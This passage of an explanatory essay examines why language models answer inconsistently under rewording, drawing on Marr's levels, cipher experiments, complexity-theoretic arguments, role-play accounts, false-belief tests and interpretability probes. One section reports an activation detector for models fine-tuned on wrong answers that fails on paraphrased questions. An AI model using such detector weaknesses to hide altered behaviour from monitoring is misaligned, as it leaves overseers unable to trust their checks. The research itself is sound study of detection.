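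Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that if hospitals or patients all consult the same model, its repeated answers will replace many people's judgements, so it matters whether those answers show the same range of opinion. That is a good reason to compare a model's answers with a population's, but the model's steadiness still doesn't measure how much it resembles a person.

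A researcher could try to create a population by having a model play many different people. Dickerson and colleagues tried something similar by putting examples of one person's choices in the prompt, but the models still failed to reproduce that person's preferences.

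## What unstable answers show about how a model works inside

A model's unstable answers might reveal something about how it works, whether or not people's answers are steadier. Researchers have drawn three conclusions: the model has no stable trait for a test to measure, it solves the task by a different procedure from people, and its architecture (the design of the network) is unlike that of the mind. Evidence for one of these conclusions may not support the others. For example, a model could have no stable personality and still infer that someone holds a false belief in much the same way people do.

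### Marr's three levels of analysis

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any information-processing system, including the brain, at three levels. As Keller and Eisenmann summarise them, the computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level the procedure it uses, and the implementational level the physical parts, such as neurons, that carry out the procedure.

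Suppose two devices both answer 56 when someone enters 7 × 8. At the computational level they do the same thing. But they differ at the algorithmic level if one adds 7 eight times and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. Either procedure could run on brass gears or on a silicon chip. If someone then enters 58 × 94 and the table stops at 12 × 12, only the device that adds will get it right. The failure shows which procedure each device uses, but not whether it runs on gears or a chip.

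The three conclusions about language models roughly match Marr's levels.

| Conclusion | Level | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no stable trait | Computational | Its choices follow no consistent pattern across many situations and wordings |
| It uses a different procedure from people | Algorithmic | Its errors or internal activity fit one procedure and not its rivals |
| Its architecture makes it unstable | Implementational | Networks with another architecture, trained in the same way, are steadier |

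The last row makes a narrower claim than that the architecture is unlike the mind's. It doesn't take a psychology experiment to show that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, differs from a brain. Engineers already know the hardware, the calculations that turn input into output, and the training goal. Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers still can't predict many of a model's abilities from these facts, because training sets billions of parameters automatically. The procedure a model uses for a particular task is therefore mostly unknown, and unstable answers could be most informative about that procedure.

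### Similar text and similar meaning

Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise differently from people. In machine learning, generalisation means doing a task well on data that were not in the training set. Researchers have good reason to expect this when the new data resemble the training data. A language model receives everything as sequences of tokens, so Schröder and colleagues expect it to generalise to similar sequences but see no guarantee that it will generalise to similar meanings. For example, "wrongfully convicted" and "rightfully convicted" are similar as text but call for different moral judgements.

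They accept that developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, but think the argument still holds because this training uses text too. They add that language models have often treated "good" and "bad" as nearly equivalent, although larger models do so less often.

The argument about tokens predicts the under-sensitivity that Schröder and colleagues found in their moral scenarios. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that models will fail. People also receive language only as sounds, letters or signs, and still respond to its meaning. The researchers could answer that people have other sources of information, such as sight and touch, but that is a different argument.

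The stage at which the network compares two texts also matters. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which it revises in each layer using the preceding text. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, but lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Two sentences that differ by one word can therefore have very different numbers in later layers.

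Text similarity also fails to explain some over-sensitivity. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" with "(A)", they changed only a few characters, yet many of the models' answers switched to a different scenario. If similar text produced similar answers, this change should have made almost no difference.

In tests by Schröder and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini both reacted weakly to the edits, but in different scenarios. On the edited scenarios, Llama's ratings correlated at 0.71 with GPT-3.5's and at 0.92 with those of Centaur, which is built from Llama. All four models are transformers trained on large amounts of text, so differences in their training probably affect which edits they react weakly to.

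### Errors that follow probability

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes more specific predictions. Like Marr, McCoy and colleagues start from the problem a system developed to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks and with probable answers, even where probability should make no difference.

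One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whether or not the message makes sense. The table shows some results for GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced.

| Task | Condition | Accuracy | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probable message | 51% | Improbable message | 13% |
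| Reverse a list of words | Probable result | 97% | Improbable result | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encode a message in a cipher | Probable message | 21% | Improbable message | 11% |

The errors can be fluent. When a message that began "Well, it was not exactly planned" was encoded with a shift of 12 places, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 decoded the same message correctly with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common in internet text.

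Bayes' rule shows how a common answer can win against the evidence in the prompt:

P(right | prompt) / P(rival | prompt) = [P(prompt | right) / P(prompt | rival)] × [P(right) / P(rival)]

Suppose the prompt favours the right answer over a single rival by 10 to 1. The right answer then has a probability of 91 per cent if the two are equally common, but only 9 per cent if the rival is a hundred times more common. A similar effect may explain why GPT-3.5 answered that Sam thought a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" held chocolate, since people in stories usually believe the labels they read.

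This explanation predicts systematic failures, with errors wherever the usual answer is wrong. That alone doesn't distinguish models from people, who also tend to hear the more probable word in a noisy room. The models' performance seems less human in how much it depends on the message, since a person could do the task by counting along the alphabet.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that is also out of date. It decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable, so the probability of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy. How common the task was had much less effect. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters, a rarer task, with 99.9 per cent.

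Scores this close to the maximum could hide a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare acronym task than on the common one. Counting these tokens can reveal difficulty that accuracy doesn't show, much as reaction times can with people.

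Ciphers can also help distinguish between procedures. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used them because a cipher's difficulty can vary separately from its familiarity. A model that has memorised solutions should do best with the shifts that are common online, while one that works through the steps but sometimes slips should do worse as the number of steps rises. They found effects of probability and memorisation, together with what they call "hallmarks of true reasoning". These results are stronger evidence about procedure than a count of changed answers, because each procedure should produce its own pattern of errors. They also suggest that a model can combine several procedures in one task.

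### A proof about learning from data

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer could supply them. They conclude that any AI system built in the near future can only be a decoy. Schröder and colleagues cite the proof as a reason to expect that language models will respond differently from people on some inputs.

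Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the argument and disputes it. The proof concerns a learner that receives examples of situations paired with human behaviour. The learner has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that count as human-like in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a random choice, and ε(n) is a margin above that rate, which may shrink as the problem size n grows, but not too quickly. The program therefore only has to do somewhat better than chance. The argument has four steps.

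1. Take a problem already known to be intractable. The solver gets examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true.
2. Suppose somebody had an efficient method for learning human-like behaviour, and apply it to these examples.
3. If the method finds a program that clearly beats a coin toss, the perfect program must exist. If it finds none, the perfect program probably doesn't.
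4. The method would therefore solve the intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

Step 2 depends on the strong assumption that the learning method must work on any pattern of data an efficient program could generate, because the examples in the intractable problem have nothing to do with human behaviour. Guerzhoy objects that human behaviour is far more structured than such data has to be. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. In his view, the proof shows only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

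He supports this by replacing "human behaviour" in the argument with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The proof then appears to show that no neural network can learn to label the photographs, but networks had learned to do so by 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One way to repair the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include patterns that no learner can learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people's working memory is limited, so they often use pen and paper, and a learner that sees the steps they write down may have a much easier task. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour precisely and deal with learners whose design happens to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible.

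His objection seems right, because a result about the worst case doesn't establish what happens in a particular case. Even a repaired proof would explain little about unstable answers, since it would apply to learners of any architecture and wouldn't show whether the failures appear when someone relabels the options or only in very unusual situations.

Van Rooij and Guest also make an argument that doesn't depend on the proof. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* (2026), Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. A model could likewise predict what people do without explaining why. This is true even of a model whose answers never change with the wording, so perfect stability wouldn't show that a model uses the same procedure as people.

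### A failure and the ability behind it

Defenders of the models reply that a wrong answer to one wording may reflect performance and not competence.

Keller and Eisenmann argue that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary even among people. They think many critics instead assume that a system either has an ability at a human level or lacks it entirely. On that view, a single significant difference from people shows that a model has no theory of mind. They read Ullman's conclusion from his altered stories as an example of this reasoning.

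They also argue that a model trained only to predict text could have learned something more complex. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This shows that a simple goal can lead to complex abilities, but not which abilities a particular language model has.

The point about degrees is a good reply to the claim that language models have no theory of mind at all. But a model's ability may still work only with some kinds of story. If a model keeps failing as researchers remove one obstacle after another, it becomes less plausible that the model has the ability but something is preventing it from showing it.

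How much a failure matters also depends on what a researcher means by understanding. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework by Huili Chen and others that distinguishes the ability to reliably give suitable answers from having a suitable internal model of the world. Unstable answers count directly against the first kind of understanding but are only indirect evidence against the second. To assess the second, researchers need to look inside the network.

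In work that Keller and Eisenmann summarise, Lennart Bürger and others trained a simple classifier to tell whether a statement was true from the activity it produced in the layers of Llama-3-8B, a small 2024 model. Using layer 12, the classifier correctly classified 94 per cent of the statements in a test set of clear truths and lies. Keller and Eisenmann infer that a model can give a wrong answer even when its middle layers represent what is true. That would literally be a failure of performance. However, the classifier shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

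### Many characters in one model

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed another way to interpret changing answers in *Role play with large language models* (2023), which treats a chatbot as playing a character. The network assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, so many characters fit the conversation at any point, and each new line narrows the range.

"Role play with large language models" illustrates this instability with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object normally picks one and sticks to it, but a language model doesn't need to choose in advance. If the user asks it to generate its final reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well.

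On this account, a personality questionnaire measures whichever characters the prompt has made likely, and the model may have no personality of its own. The account supports the conclusion that there is no stable trait, but does not treat changes in the answers as a malfunction. It also fits Salecha and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 described itself more favourably after being told that an item came from a personality test, since this could suggest a character who wants to make a good impression.

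Role play can explain some changes in self-description, but probably not the effects of symbols and layout. Nothing about the label "(A)" suggests a different speaker from "Case 1". Schwager and colleagues also told their models which person to play, and equivalent prompts still produced different answers. A short description can fit many different people, but they compared the models' full probabilities for each answer, not single samples. If two prompts left the same range of characters open, those probabilities should have matched.

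### The same architecture with different stability

A researcher could not infer a model's architecture from unstable answers alone, because models with the same architecture can differ in how stable their answers are. Switching on reasoning improved Claude's answers to altered false-belief stories, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed biases in moral dilemmas that the base model and Centaur did not. In both cases the network's basic design stayed the same.

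The architecture may still matter. Some designs may learn to favour the last option in a list more easily than others, and training may then strengthen or weaken that bias. To test this, researchers would have to give networks with different architectures the same text and the same later training. If one design's answers still changed much more under harmless rewordings, that would be evidence that the design contributes to the instability.

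### False-belief reasoning in 41 open models

Researchers can learn more about what causes a model's answers when they know its size and how much text it was trained on, but companies often keep these details secret. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) therefore used 41 models whose weights anyone can download, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

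They gave the models 12 stories in which somebody moves an object from a starting place to a new one. Each story had 16 versions. The owner was either present or absent during the move, and the last sentence began either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers also varied which place the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last, so a model couldn't do well by always choosing a place in the same position. For each version they calculated

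log odds = log P(starting place) − log P(new place)

The value should be positive when the owner missed the move and negative when the owner saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds changed reliably with what the owner knew, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the best models reached 74.5 per cent. In an earlier study, 613 people each read one version and were right 82.7 per cent of the time.

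Trott and colleagues then tested whether the models' probabilities could account for people's answers. For every model, the researchers predicted people's answers better when they also considered whether the owner had seen the move. People were therefore responding to the owner's knowledge in a way that none of the models fully captured.

People were more likely to choose the starting place when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for", perhaps because "John thinks" hints that John is wrong. The models on average showed the same tendency, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. A model that changes its answer after a rewording is therefore not always using a different procedure from people, since both may have picked up the same hint.

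Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the hint from how people use the word "thinks", but must keep track of the situation in the story to work out what the owner knows. This plausibly explains why the models matched people on one effect and not the other, but the study didn't examine the models' internal activity to test it.

Larger models were generally more accurate, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a clear effect. The best model had 13 billion parameters, and if the trend continued, a model ten times its size would roughly match people. This projection is rough, because size, training text and instruction tuning together explained 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and the best model beat others more than twice its size.

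All five families are transformers, so the wide range of scores is another reason not to blame the architecture alone. The study left out the strongest closed models, and it took answers from next-word probabilities, so the models had no chance to reason first. It shows that these 41 models fell short of people under those conditions, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn the skill from text.

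### A detector that failed on paraphrases

Researchers can also study instability by checking whether a model's internal activity changes when the wording does. Zolfaghari (2026) reports what looks like a dramatic example in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*.

Zolfaghari took five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters and further trained two versions of each, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Simple classifiers then learned to use the models' internal activity to tell the two versions apart. The measure of a classifier's performance is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random example from the wrong-answer version higher than one from the right-answer version. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

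| Test questions | AUC |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, the set used in training | 0.9997 to 1.00 |
| MMLU, a different set of questions | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA | 0.52 to 0.59 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the detector depends heavily on how the original questions were phrased. The detector's failure is weak evidence that the models represent a question and its paraphrase in unrelated ways.

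A detector picks out one pattern that separates its training examples, and the network may contain others. In an invented example, two features of the internal activity separate two versions of a model. The first reflects phrasing and is +5 for the wrong-answer version and −5 for the other. The second reflects the content of the training and is +0.3 and −0.3. A detector that adds the two numbers separates the versions perfectly on the original questions. If paraphrasing spreads the phrasing feature evenly between −5 and +5 in both versions, that detector's AUC falls to about 0.56. A detector that used only the content feature would still score 1, because the paraphrasing does not change that feature.

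The results also give reasons to doubt that the detector depends on the phrasing of particular questions. If it did, it should have failed on the MMLU questions too, but it worked well on them even though they share neither wording nor subject matter with the training set. One would also expect milder paraphrases to lower the score less, but all three kinds produced almost the same scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.59 after word substitutions, 0.59 after changes of sentence structure and 0.58 after translation into another language and back.

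The paraphrase test used 106 questions that Zolfaghari had held back, but the reported results don't include a score for those questions in their original wording. Some difference in the test other than the rewording may therefore have lowered the scores.

It is also uncertain what the detector had learned to detect. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari trained pairs of models on random data unrelated to right or wrong answers, and classifiers could separate these models almost perfectly too, so further training of any kind seems to leave a recognisable trace. The trace from the random data pointed in a largely different direction from the one the main detector used, which is some evidence that the detector had found more than a general trace of further training.

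A pattern in a network's activity may have no effect on its answers. Zolfaghari tried to change the models' answers by adding the detected pattern to their activity, but the effects were small and inconsistent, and the output often turned into repeated fragments. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models use the pattern.

### How to test whether two wordings share a representation

A better test would compare the activity produced by different versions of the same question. Suppose a researcher gives a model the original story about Nadia's keys, a thorough paraphrase, and the original with the added sentence in which Tom texts her. The text of the original is closer to the third version, but its meaning is closer to the paraphrase. For each layer, the researcher can turn the activity for each version into a list of numbers and measure how similar two lists are:

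similarity(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²)

If the model responds only to similar text, the original should stay closer in every layer to the version with the added sentence than to the paraphrase. If it represents what Nadia knows, the original and the paraphrase should become closer in some layers, at least in the activity related to her knowledge. Neuroscientists use related comparisons to study brain recordings, and Keller and Eisenmann note that researchers have since applied them to artificial networks.

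Similar activity wouldn't be enough to show a shared procedure, for the same reason that Centaur's success in predicting brain activity wasn't. The researcher would also need to intervene, for example by copying the relevant activity from the version with the text message into the original story. If this changed the answer from "blue" to "red", the copied activity would have helped produce the new answer. If the intervention also worked on the paraphrase, the model would probably be using part of the same procedure for both wordings.

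Some methods can already trace steps of this kind. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Emmanuel Ameisen and others on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. When the researchers asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they could follow its activity from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

Researchers could trace how the model answers several wordings of a question like this. If the step through Texas appeared every time but the final answers differed, the instability would come from a later stage. If it appeared with only some wordings, the model would be using different procedures for the same question. For now the method works with only some types of prompt, because researchers can't interpret all the patterns of activity they find.
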